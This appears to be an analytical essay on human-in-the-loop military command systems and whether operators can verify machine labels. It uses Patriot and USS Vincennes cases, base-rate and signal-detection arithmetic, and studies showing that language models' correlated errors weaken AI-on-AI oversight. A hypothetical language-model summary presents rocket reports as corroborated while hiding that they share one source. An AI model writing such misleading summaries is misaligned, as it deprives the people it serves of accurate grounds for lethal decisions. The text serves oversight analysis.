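# Human-in-the-Loop Command Systems and the Operator's Ability to Verify Information

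## How a command system informs the person who decides

A command system is the set of people, sensors, software and displays through which a commander learns of a situation and gives orders. Armed forces use them aboard warships, in air-defence batteries and in headquarters on land. Many of these systems cannot use force until a person approves, an arrangement called a human in the loop. The operator is the person who acts on the system's output or approves it, and may be a junior officer at a console or the commander. Machines now do much of the work of finding and labelling things and proposing responses, so the operator's approval is often based on information that no person has seen in its original form.

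Suppose an officer at a warship's air-defence console sees a symbol whose shape and colour mean a hostile aircraft, along with a number, a height, a speed and a recommendation to fire. She has about a minute to approve the launch, and she cannot see any aircraft at that distance. The software produced the symbol through a series of inferences, discarding some of its information at each step.

### From the echo to the approval

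The process starts when a radar sends out radio energy and measures what comes back, from aircraft but also from waves, rain and birds. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) describes how the software then infers that an object exists if the returning energy is sufficiently concentrated in space, time and frequency. This inference is called a detection. The software discards energy that is too weak or too diffuse, and reduces each detection to a point with a position and a time. If the designers lower the detection threshold, the system misses fewer real objects but displays more that don't exist.

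A moment later the radar produces another point, and the software has to determine whether both points come from the same object. If it links them and keeps adding later points, the result is a track, which is a running record of one object with a number, a course and a speed. When two aircraft cross at similar heights, there can be several plausible ways to connect the points, but the display normally shows only the one the software picked, without the uncertainty.

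Software, or a crew member with software's help, then classifies the object by comparing the track's height, speed and course, and any reply to an electronic identification signal, with written rules or with patterns from past examples. The result is a one-word label, such as "hostile", that leaves out the reasons for the classification and the next most likely label. Unless the designers took care to show the margin, an aircraft that barely met the test carries the same symbol as one that met it easily.

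The recommendation matches the supposed threat to a weapon and a time to fire, and omits the lower-scoring alternatives and the assumptions behind the scores. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, distinguishes descriptive outputs, such as the label "armoured fighting vehicle", from prescriptive ones. Its example of a prescriptive output gives 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and names long-range artillery as the best response. Showing the 85% is better than showing no figure, but it measures confidence about what the vehicle is, and an operator in a hurry could easily take it as a measure of how good an idea the strike is.

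Finally, the officer approves or refuses. She passes on only that decision, so her doubts are lost, as the software's uncertainty was.

A single symbol on an officer's screen can hide the combined errors of several steps. Suppose that detection, tracking, classification and recommendation are each right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. All four will then be right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Real errors don't fit this model exactly, and a wrong track may still yield a right label by luck, but a chain of steps can be considerably less reliable than each step alone.

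Engineers have a standard division of this work into four functions, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, three researchers on how people work with machines, set out in 2000. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. On the warship, the radar and its detection software acquire information, and the tracking and classification software analyses it. The recommendation is part of choosing an action, and the missile carries the action out. The officer's approval comes between the last two functions. Arguments about autonomous weapons also tend to focus on who chooses and who fires, but before that, the officer depends on the machine to acquire and analyse information. A designer can leave the choice entirely to her and still determine what she believes she is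 choosing about. Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways make this point about newer software in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, writing that such tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

### A video feed and a radar track

How much the operator depends on the early functions varies with the sensor. Hew, who works in Australia's defence science organisation, distinguishes extended human sensors from object-inferencing sensors. The first kind extends the reach of a person's own senses. A video camera, for example, measures the light at a distant place and presents it to the viewer as if it had entered her eyes there. The second kind, of which radar is his standard example, applies an algorithm to its measurements and reports that an object exists and what its properties are. Hew argues that object-inferencing sensors inevitably lead to a display made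 of symbols, because the symbols depict the inferences. He concentrates on these sensors because they dominate air and missile defence, where radar reaches further than cameras.

Suppose the same aircraft appears on a video feed and as a radar track. If the video is clear enough, an officer can see a row of cabin windows and reject the label "fighter", because she sees the evidence separately from the label. With the radar track, she has only the label and a few numbers beside it, so if the software misidentified the aircraft, the symbol may still look normal.

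Whether a sensor is object-inferencing depends on how the device is set up and used rather than on the device itself. Hew notes that an algorithm can turn a camera into an object-inferencing sensor, as face-detection software does in a digital camera. Early radar operators, by contrast, watched the raw echoes on a scope and did the inferring themselves, a skill that took time to acquire. An army that adds recognition software to its drone video has therefore changed which kind of sensor its operators use, if they now look at boxes and labels instead of the picture. Video can also mislead, because a camera shows a limited area from one angle, somebody chose where to point it, and a person can misread what she sees. However, a colleague looking at the same picture might catch her mistake.

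### Approving, supervising, and neither

A person can have three relations to a system that is able to use force, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if she does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for her to act. When a person only supervises, the system goes ahead unless she stops it. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries worked this way in the Iraq war. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, recounts that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often wrong. The batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. In the third arrangement, the system acts alone, and nobody can approve or veto the particular engagement.

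Official categories divide these systems slightly differently. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. Supervision is most common where attacks are too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve each response. The policy itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts from its special senior review some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against such attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what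 "autonomous weapons" means.

Keeping a human in the loop is the current norm, at least on paper, but it is under pressure. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters who read the document write that it anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates the action to ones in which AI initiates it and humans monitor. It also includes the possibility that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

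### What decision-support systems do now

Most of the new software consists of decision-support systems, which gather information, classify things or recommend actions, and leave the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, and describes a shift since then towards models that derive their patterns from large bodies of data. A rule-based program gives the same output for the same input, and somebody can in principle show the operator the rule. A trained model, in the ICRC's example, labels an object a missile to the degree that it resembles the things labelled "missile" in the training data, and it may be unclear, even to the people who built the model, why it labelled a given object as it did.

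The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone footage. In Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS calls it "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and information on where forces are deployed. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson puts the number of data feeds at more than 179.

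After fusing information, a command system ranks the results. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical but realistic example. Analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite pictures of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When news comes that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The revised plan uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, which changes the estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians.

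Language models, which generate text, are the newest layer. They let a user question the system in ordinary English and have it write an assessment or a set of options, so people without technical training can use it. They also raise throughput. Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. (These are targets the system can handle, not targets struck.) *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) had already raised concerns about the breadth of these products. It describes early demonstrations in which one chatbot identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed courses of action and sent commands to a remote vehicle, and it warns that a friendly interface encourages operators to use a tool for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

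Before the Iran war, Holland Michel wrote that modern machine learning was not yet widely used in the systems closest to the use of force. That has since changed, though unevenly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) judge that most military systems of this kind remain in development, and list the ones in use: Maven in the US-Israeli war against Iran, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva in Ukraine, and Gospel and Lavender in Israel's operations in Gaza. Medicine and aviation have their own systems. Kahn and colleagues also report that, with Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This saving in labour may also have removed a safeguard, because many of those two thousand people handled some piece of the evidence, and any of them might have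 noticed that a piece was wrong.

### Why so much rests on the approval

The law of armed conflict, as the ICRC explains, requires human beings to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and it holds them responsible. A machine cannot comply with the law or answer for breaking it, so a person has to make the final decision. US policy calls for weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That policy does not cover software that only makes recommendations, but officials and vendors describe such software in similar terms. Palantir says its system makes no lethal decisions and that the choice and approval of targets stay under human control, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026). *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture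 to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian forces, requires human approval for every recommendation that could affect operations or weapons, and has the software show the chain of evidence for each threat estimate.

Human approval is a safeguard that lowers the proportion of wrong strikes only if the operator has some way of identifying them. If a system recommends 100 strikes and ten rest on a false classification, an operator who can identify some of the errors might refuse eight of the ten. A cautious operator who has no way of identifying them might refuse ten recommendations at random. On average, she would refuse nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, and nine of the 90 strikes she approved would be wrong. The error rate would still be 10%, as it was before her review.

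The officer on the warship may still usefully judge whether a shot is worth its risks, whether the rules of engagement allow it, and whether it would be wiser to wait. But these judgments only settle what to do if the aircraft is hostile, and she depends on the machine to establish that. Holland Michel suggests that when a system merges several analyses into one output, the user may be left to decide only whether to rely on the system at all. Manson describes an army artillery targeter, at first a sceptic, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 blamed the problem on speed. Speed is part of it, but an hour might help the officer no more than a minute if every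 source open to her repeats what the radar software concluded.

A person in the loop gave approval before the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and before some 120 children were killed at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. How much is that approval worth if the person cannot check the facts behind it?

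## What it means to verify a machine's report

The officer on the warship could ask the sailor beside her whether he sees the hostile symbol too, reread the height and speed, or remind herself that the radar did well in last month's exercise. None of these would tell her much about whether the aircraft is hostile, even though they feel like checks. A definition of verifying should make clear why.

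To verify a report is to test it against evidence that is independent of its source and could show it to be false. Suppose radar software labels an aircraft hostile, and the operator calls it by radio. If someone answers with an airline's flight number and turns away when she asks, she has evidence against the label that did not come from the software. If the aircraft stays silent and keeps coming, she has more reason to believe the label. The Patriot batteries of the 1991 Gulf War lacked this kind of independent evidence when they recorded their own results. A battery recorded a probable kill if its missile detonated near the point where the battery had calculated that the target should be, so a battery that had calculated the wrong point could still record a kill.

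Verifying in this sense doesn't require certainty. The person answering on the radio could be lying, but even a weak check counts if its result tends to be different for a fighter than for an airliner.

### What the operator needs

An operator can verify a machine's report only if independent evidence exists. For an aircraft beyond the horizon, that evidence might be a radio call, an airline timetable, another ship's radar or the view from a friendly fighter. Some of these are more independent than others. The other ship's radar is a separate machine, but two aircraft flying close together could confuse both radars in the same way. A pilot looking out of a cockpit would make different mistakes.

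To verify a machine's report, the operator needs access to the evidence behind it. In Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), Khyati Singh describes an analyst who receives a target as already "validated" but cannot see the millions of data points behind the software's conclusion. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that people monitor badly when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems.

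To verify a report, the operator needs time to find the evidence, read it and act on it. How much time depends heavily on the form of the evidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. Finding out whether a large maze has a way through can take a long search, but checking a path already drawn takes a few seconds, because the checker only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A minute may therefore be enough for one kind of check but not for another.

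Even with enough time, an operator needs the skill to interpret what she finds. Someone who checks a maze has to know what counts as a legal path, and an officer who has never learnt how engines and exhaust look in infrared gets little from an infrared picture. Gaube and colleagues distinguish noticing a cue from interpreting it, which is useful because a good display can make a cue easier to notice without making it easier to interpret.

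Finally, she needs the power to act on the result, by refusing, delaying or asking for another look. An officer who discovers the error but cannot stop the launch has, strictly speaking, verified the report. The condition is still necessary because armed forces put a person in the loop to change what happens, and finding an error protects people only if it can affect the outcome.

These conditions overlap with the four requirements for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): causal power, epistemic access (being in a position to know what matters), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same four to study user interfaces. Causal power is roughly the power to act, and epistemic access covers the other four conditions here. Self-control and fitting intentions affect whether an operator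 who can check a report will do so, since a tired or indifferent one may not. They don't help when no check is available to her.

### The item, the sensor and the date

People easily confuse three questions about a hostile label: whether the aircraft is hostile, whether the radar and its software are working and the crew is using them within their tested limits, and whether the information is still current. Answering yes to one question doesn't answer the others.

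Hew argues that a commander who works from symbols must be able to ascertain that they are true, and he mostly asks for a check of the sensor. The commander must be able to validate that the sensor is in working order and that the crew is using it in a way that gives correct results with high confidence. If the crew uses it in particular atmospheric conditions, simulations or field trials should already have cleared that use. His proposal is practical because the crew can do most of the work before a battle and doesn't need to see the aircraft. However, a radar that mislabels 5% of harmless aircraft will keep doing so even in perfect order. The commander can therefore use Hew's check to estimate how often labels will be wrong, but not to determine whether a particular label is wrong.

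Checking individual reports can't replace checking their source either. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report from a developer who monitors a system's output over many cases for drift in its performance. The radiologist may never notice a slow decline because each error looks like a one-off. The developer's statistics don't show which patient got the wrong diagnosis.

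A system's tested limits matter even when it is working properly. According to Holland Michel's report for the ICRC, the satellite coordinates US forces often used to locate targets in the early stages of the 2003 Iraq war were accurate only to within 100 metres. A receiver could therefore work as designed and still give a position that covered several buildings, so an operator needed other evidence to know which one to strike.

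A report can be out of date even if the sensor worked properly and the object was correctly identified. A sharp satellite photograph of soldiers drilling in a yard is good evidence that the building was a barracks on the day it was taken. To verify that the building is still a barracks, the operator needs a newer observation, because re-examining the photograph or testing the satellite cannot show its current use. She also needs the date of the photograph to know that it may be out of date.

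### Agreeing with a report and understanding it

An operator can agree with a report without having tested it. If she expects an attack and the display labels a contact hostile, she may feel that she has confirmed the label. Her agreement is evidence only to the extent that her expectation came from a source other than the display. The ICRC warns that people are especially likely to over-rely on a machine's output when it matches what they already expected. This is one form of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's cue even when the available evidence contradicts it.

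An operator can understand why the software produced a label without having verified it, but the two are easily confused, and some proposals for human control treat them as the same. The comprehension test, one of Singh's three tests of meaningful control, asks whether the operator can explain why the system recommends a target. In her view, an operator who can't do this cannot validate the target. But suppose the software labelled an aircraft hostile because it took off from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and didn't answer a warning. The officer understands every step, and the aircraft may still be an airliner from an airport that shares its runway with an air force. Singh's test is more useful where it asks the operator to know the system's shortcomings, for example that it can't tell a fighter carrying a weapon from a civilian carrying a shovel. An operator who knows these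 shortcomings still has to verify the labels, but knows which ones most need it.

Fok and Weld apply the distinction to a puzzling result in research on explainable AI, which aims to build systems that give reasons for their outputs. Experimenters had expected that people who saw an AI's reasons would follow good advice and reject bad advice, but this mostly did not happen. Many of the explanations highlighted the features that had weighed most in the AI's answer, such as certain words in a film review. If a review begins by praising the special effects but ends in disappointment, a system that wrongly calls it positive will highlight the praise. The highlighted words are in the review and are positive, so the explanation looks reasonable even though the answer is wrong. An explanation can also look bad when the answer is right, and then the person either rejects a correct answer or has to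 solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld's table lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer itself, for instance by showing the path through a maze, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The explanation did not allow such a check in the other 24. Of these, 21 showed no gain over the better of the two alone, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations helped, because people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is clear, but it supports their theory less strongly than a prediction made in advance would have, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

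For command systems, the lesson is mostly about what to display next to a label. "Vehicle pattern, weight 0.8" gives a reason for the label, but an analyst can examine the picture of the vehicles, with its time and place, and disagree.

### Five cases that test the definition

Whether a second analyst provides a check depends on which claim he is checking and what evidence he has. If he looks at the same screen as the first officer, he can verify her reading, and may well notice if she misread a height of 7,000 feet as 17,000. He can't verify the machine's label for the aircraft, because he has no evidence about the aircraft that she lacks. With a video feed he could test the label too, provided he looked before hearing her opinion.

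Suppose a targeting program and a program that estimates civilian harm both list a building as a military facility. If both copied the entry from one database, the operator has only one record, and an old error in it will appear in both programs. She could reasonably mistake the matching entries for independent confirmation. She can discover the shared source only if each entry shows its provenance, meaning the record of where the information came from, when, and what anyone did to it.

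Separate systems can make the same errors even if they don't share a database. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that three language models from different companies made on 568 forecasting questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rose and fell exactly together. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that have the same developer, share an architecture, or are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Models have improved a good deal since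 these studies, and if the trend has continued, they are now worse checks on each other. None of these studies used military systems, so they don't show how large the overlap would be on a battlefield, but they are a reason to measure it before treating a second model as an independent check.

An explanation written by the classifying model is not independent of the report it explains. A language model that has mistaken an airliner for a fighter can produce a fluent paragraph in favour of "fighter", and the paragraph would probably read much the same if the label were right. The explanation verifies nothing by itself, but it can still be useful if it leads the analyst to evidence that can verify the report, such as an intercepted message she can open and read in full. Fok and Weld go further and argue that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes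 how the model reached its answer, so long as it lets the person check the answer. This seems right, with a reservation for cases where the model also selects the evidence. If it shows the analyst three frames out of forty, she can verify what is in those three but can't rule out that the other thirty-seven contradict them.

A search is similarly limited in what it can rule out. A path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, and a video with no visible children doesn't prove that the building is empty. Holland Michel makes the same point about sensors that cannot detect hidden objects.

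A false transponder signal is a harder case, because every machine involved can be working. A transponder is a device on an aircraft that answers a radio query with a code that helps show whose aircraft it is. If a hostile pilot sends a civilian code, the ship's receiver can pick it up correctly and the display can show it exactly. A technician who compared the display with the received signal would find no fault, but he would have verified only that the aircraft sent that code. The claim that the aircraft is civilian would still depend on a code the hostile pilot chose. To test that claim, the officer needs evidence that the pilot can't choose at will, such as what another pilot sees from alongside.

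A display can also mislead when the signal is genuine. On the USS Vincennes, the crew's display showed a code regularly used by Iranian military aircraft next to the symbol for the approaching airliner. Hew considers it plausible, though officials never confirmed it, that the equipment was still querying the area around the airport the airliner had left, and that a military aircraft there sent the reply. If so, the error was in attributing the code to the airliner, and examining the code itself could not have revealed it.

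The last case is a well-calibrated confidence score, meaning that 85% of the objects scored at 85% are labeled correctly. Such a score is valuable because it shows the operator how large the risk is. But it can't help her separate the 85 correct labels in every 100 from the 15 wrong ones, because it already reflects everything the software took from the sensor. A video of the object is also only probabilistic evidence, but it could help her because it adds information that the software did not use. Calibration is also fragile. Holland Michel points out that even subtle differences in how the data are collected can cause errors, and cites a US Air Force targeting program whose apparent success rate of 90% turned out to be more like 25%.

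### What a second look is worth

How much an operator can trust a sensor's flag depends on how rare the sensor's target is. Suppose that 1 object in 100 is hostile, and that a sensor flags 95% of hostile objects and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 objects, 1,000 are hostile and the sensor flags 950 of them. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless objects. Only 950 of the 5,900 flagged objects, or about 16%, are therefore hostile. Many people expect something near 95% because they confuse the share of hostile objects that the sensor flags with the share of flagged objects that are hostile.

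An independent check that confirms 90% of hostile objects and 10% of harmless ones would confirm 855 of the flagged hostile objects and 495 of the flagged harmless ones, so 63% of the objects that pass would be hostile. A second check, equally accurate and independent of both the sensor and the first check, would leave about 770 hostile objects and 50 harmless ones, raising that share to 94%.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, lets us update by multiplying odds. The odds that a random object is hostile are 1 to 99. A flag is 19 times as likely for a hostile object as for a harmless one (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 19. Each independent confirmation multiplies them by 9 (90% against 10%). Rereading the same sensor leaves the odds unchanged, because it would show the same flag whether or not the object was hostile.

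The proportion of hostile objects before anybody looks is the base rate. This is how the result changes with it, for the same sensor and the same checks:

| Base rate | After the flag | After rereading the same sensor | After one independent check | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 68% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 16% | 63% | 94% |
| 9 in about 41,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 25% |

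When half of all objects are hostile, a flagged object has a 95% chance of being hostile before any check. That is slightly higher than its chance after two confirming checks when 1 in 100 objects is hostile. The flag is also harder to overrule. If a check fails to confirm it, the object is still hostile about 68% of the time, compared with 2% at the lower base rate.

The last row uses figures from the 2003 Iraq war, but its sensor is hypothetical. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in that war. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A sensor far better than the one in the table, mislabelling only one friendly sortie in a thousand, would still have produced about 41 false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board said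 that with so many flights and batteries, even very unlikely failures could lead to friendly aircraft being shot down. It also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which should have been one of the main independent checks, "performed very poorly".

The calculation simplifies reality in several ways. In practice, checks are rarely either fully independent or pure copies. Suppose that the second source repeats the sensor's label in half of all cases and works independently in the other half. A confirmation then raises the 16% to only 25%, whereas a fully independent check would have raised it to 63%. The operator sees the same word, "confirmed", in both situations. A new sweep by the same radar is also only partly independent. It can remove a random error, such as a burst of interference, but it will keep misidentifying an airliner whose height and speed match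 the pattern for a fighter.

Besides taking time, checks let some hostile objects through. An operator who fires only after the flag and two confirmations will let 230 of the 1,000 hostile objects go, 50 because the sensor missed them and 180 because the checks wrongly cleared them. For a crew under missile attack, that could be worse than a few wrong shots.

An officer has to estimate the base rate herself from the airline schedule, recent intelligence and her sense of normal traffic. A tense week can raise her estimate even if nothing in the sky has changed.

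The arithmetic can give the operator a probability of 63% or 94%, but it can't determine whether either is high enough to justify killing someone. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue against using one fixed threshold of certainty for every attack, because it neither reflects how forces choose targets nor balances what is at stake.

### The person and the machine as two detectors

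So far the operator has only collected results from sensors and checks. She may also have evidence of her own, such as a glimpse of the aircraft or a voice on the radio, and must then combine her judgment with the machine's. Engineers model this with signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s and describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise.

The theory assumes that the observer reduces the evidence to a single number. Hostile objects tend to give higher numbers than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′. An observer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The sensor in the example, which flags 95% of hostile and 5% of harmless objects, has a d′ of about 3.3, and each of the checks has a d′ of about 2.6. The observer also needs a cutoff above which she calls the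 object hostile. Moving the cutoff changes how many of each kind of error she makes, but not her sensitivity.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) describe an aided decision as the joint work of two detectors, a person and a machine. They write that the two sources are imperfectly correlated "because otherwise they would be redundant". *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes the same arrangement for weapons, in which a person and an automated module each distinguish legitimate targets from noise before the person chooses to engage or abort.

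A sensible operator uses the machine's output to adjust her own cutoff for judging an object hostile. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through a case in which hostile and harmless objects are equally common, the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. On a scale where harmless objects average −0.5 and hostile ones +0.5, the person's best cutoff without the aid is −0.69. If the aid gives an alert, she should lower it to −1.32, so that fairly weak evidence of her own is enough to act on. If the aid gives no alert, she should raise it to 0.31. In both cases she still looks at her own evidence. Without any, she would have nothing to compare with the cutoff and could only follow the alert or ignore it.

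The gains turn out to be modest even when she does everything right. For a person and a yes-or-no aid, Meyer and Kuchar find that the best combined sensitivity is close to

√(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ),

where d′ₕ is the person's sensitivity and d′ₐ is the aid's. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. A person with 1 and an aid with 2 reach only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to the better machine. And if she trusts the aid too much or too little, the pair can do worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

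These figures assume that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which is the most favourable realistic case. If two equally sensitive detectors have errors that correlate at r, combining their full readings in the best possible way gives √(2/(1 + r)) times the sensitivity of one. With no correlation, the gain is 41%. With a correlation of 0.77, the figure for the three language models, it is about 6%. Forecasting errors aren't quite the same as noise in a detector, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an operator should take little extra reassurance from a second model that agrees with the first. At a correlation of 1 the gain is zero, as when a person reads the machine's label and reports that she sees it too.

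### When a good record is enough

There is an argument against checking every report from a machine that is nearly always right. Fok and Weld compare a person who is right 60% of the time with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When the person is unsure, she should take the AI's answer, and this remains good judgment even if the answer later proves wrong. Under this strategy-graded reliance, as they call it, a person defers whenever she can expect the machine to do better than she would. Meyer and Kuchar's results strengthen the argument, since a weak second detector who insists on her own opinion can lower the performance of a strong one.

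The argument holds under three conditions, which are easy to meet with a pocket calculator but harder to meet in a war. First, the machine's record must come from circumstances like the present ones, including a similar base rate. Second, the machine must be more accurate than the operator would be with whatever independent evidence she could get. She can judge more accurately with a clear video feed and five minutes than with a symbol and ten seconds. Third, the errors she would catch by checking must do less harm than the delay.

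Heavy missile attack comes close to meeting these conditions, and the Patriot shows the argument both working and failing. The Defense Science Board found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software, a design that heavy missile attacks would require. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, which is better evidence than a battery's own record of a kill. But the same training was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board asked for more operator involvement and control, and for changes in the software, displays and training to make that possible.

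Test records can mislead in a similar way. The watchdog group POGO's *exquisite defense fails in practice* describes a missile-defence system that intercepted all twelve targets in tests between 2007 and 2015, which its maker advertised as a 100% success rate, and reports that such systems have struggled in combat. Enemies also study these records. When they learn of a weakness, whether from a publication or by trial, they create more of the cases that the machine gets wrong, so its error rate in use can rise even though the machine has not changed.

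When an operator relies on a machine's track record, someone still has to verify that record. Testers do this work, and they check how reliable the machine is instead of checking each report. They have to run trials, compare the results with what was really there and keep doing so as conditions change. Whether an operator who relies on the testers' word is still fully answerable for the shot is a moral question that can't be settled by measuring error rates.

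Operators can also take a middle course between checking everything and checking nothing. Fok and Weld mention a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right and which experienced photographers override in snow. The photographers don't need to check each picture against a light meter, because they know which scenes the camera gets wrong and can see that it is snowing. An air-defence crew could do the same if it knew which situations its software gets wrong, say a climbing aircraft near a shared airport, and could recognise them without relying on the software.

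Skipping the check is hardest to justify for a planned strike on a building. The target usually stays in place, planners may have had hours or days, and checking the site again takes little effort compared with the deaths an error would cause. The ICRC considers relying solely on one system's output unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess the information available, and it recommends systems that let people cross-check an output against another source.

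## How a display can cut the operator off from the evidence

An operator can check a label only against the evidence that reaches her, and most of it comes through a display. Every display has to leave things out. A warship's radar collects far more data than anyone could read during an attack, and a screen crowded with raw measurements would slow the crew down. But the omitted data may include what would have exposed an error, and the operator would see no sign on the screen that anything is missing.

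### What drops out on the way to the screen

A symbol on a display can replace the data behind it. On 3 July 1988, the day the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, one of the ship's large screens showed the airliner's air corridor as a single line. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the corridor's width as 20 nautical miles. The airliner flew about 3.4 miles from the centre, and the line did not show that this was well inside the corridor. The captain treated the distance as evidence against the aircraft. The drawing wasn't his only reason, since he said that other airliners had kept exactly to the centreline.

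A display can also show data about two objects as if they were one. Suppose a drone films a lorry at a junction while a listening post picks up a phone call from within the same few hundred metres. If the software attaches the call to the lorry, the analyst sees a single entry for a lorry whose driver is talking to a militia commander. The film and the recording are both genuine, but the link between them may be wrong, because the caller could have been in a shop across the road.

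Displays often show a label without its age or source, so the operator has no reason to suspect that it is out of date. In RUSI's *Human factors in complex decision-making*, Malcolm Cook of the University of Abertay writes that battlefield information can become wrong in minutes or in months, and mentions operations in the former Yugoslavia in which forces targeted the wrong buildings. He calls command systems "confirmatory oracles" because, in his view, they make people surer of what they already believe and don't help them find out what they don't know.

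A display can show a current value without showing whether it is rising or falling. An aircraft at 11,000 feet could be an airliner climbing away from an airport or a fighter diving to attack. On the Vincennes, the large screens could not show altitude in real time. An operator could read it as a number on a small display at his console, but Cummings points out that this display didn't include the rate of change. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember an earlier number and compare the two.

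When software recommends an action without giving its reasons, the operator can't see the assumptions she might have disputed. A recommendation to fire before an aircraft comes within 13 miles may depend on the assumption that it carries a missile with that range. An officer who sees the assumption can compare it with what she knows about the aircraft. If the display shows only "engage" and a countdown, she can object to the timing but not to the assumption behind it.

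A language model's summary can hide the documents it drew on. Suppose an analyst asks about a warehouse, and the model has twelve reports to work from. Nine mention rockets, but eight of those repeat the ninth, which came from a single informant. Two concern a different warehouse with a similar name. The last, from a patrol that went inside a week ago, describes sacks of flour. The model writes that multiple reports indicate that the site stores rockets, which is technically accurate. The analyst can't tell from this that all the rocket reports come from one informant, or that a patrol has been inside. She could find out in a few minutes by reading the reports. A summary also reads like a colleague's considered judgment, which makes its gaps harder to notice than those of a radar symbol.

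### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

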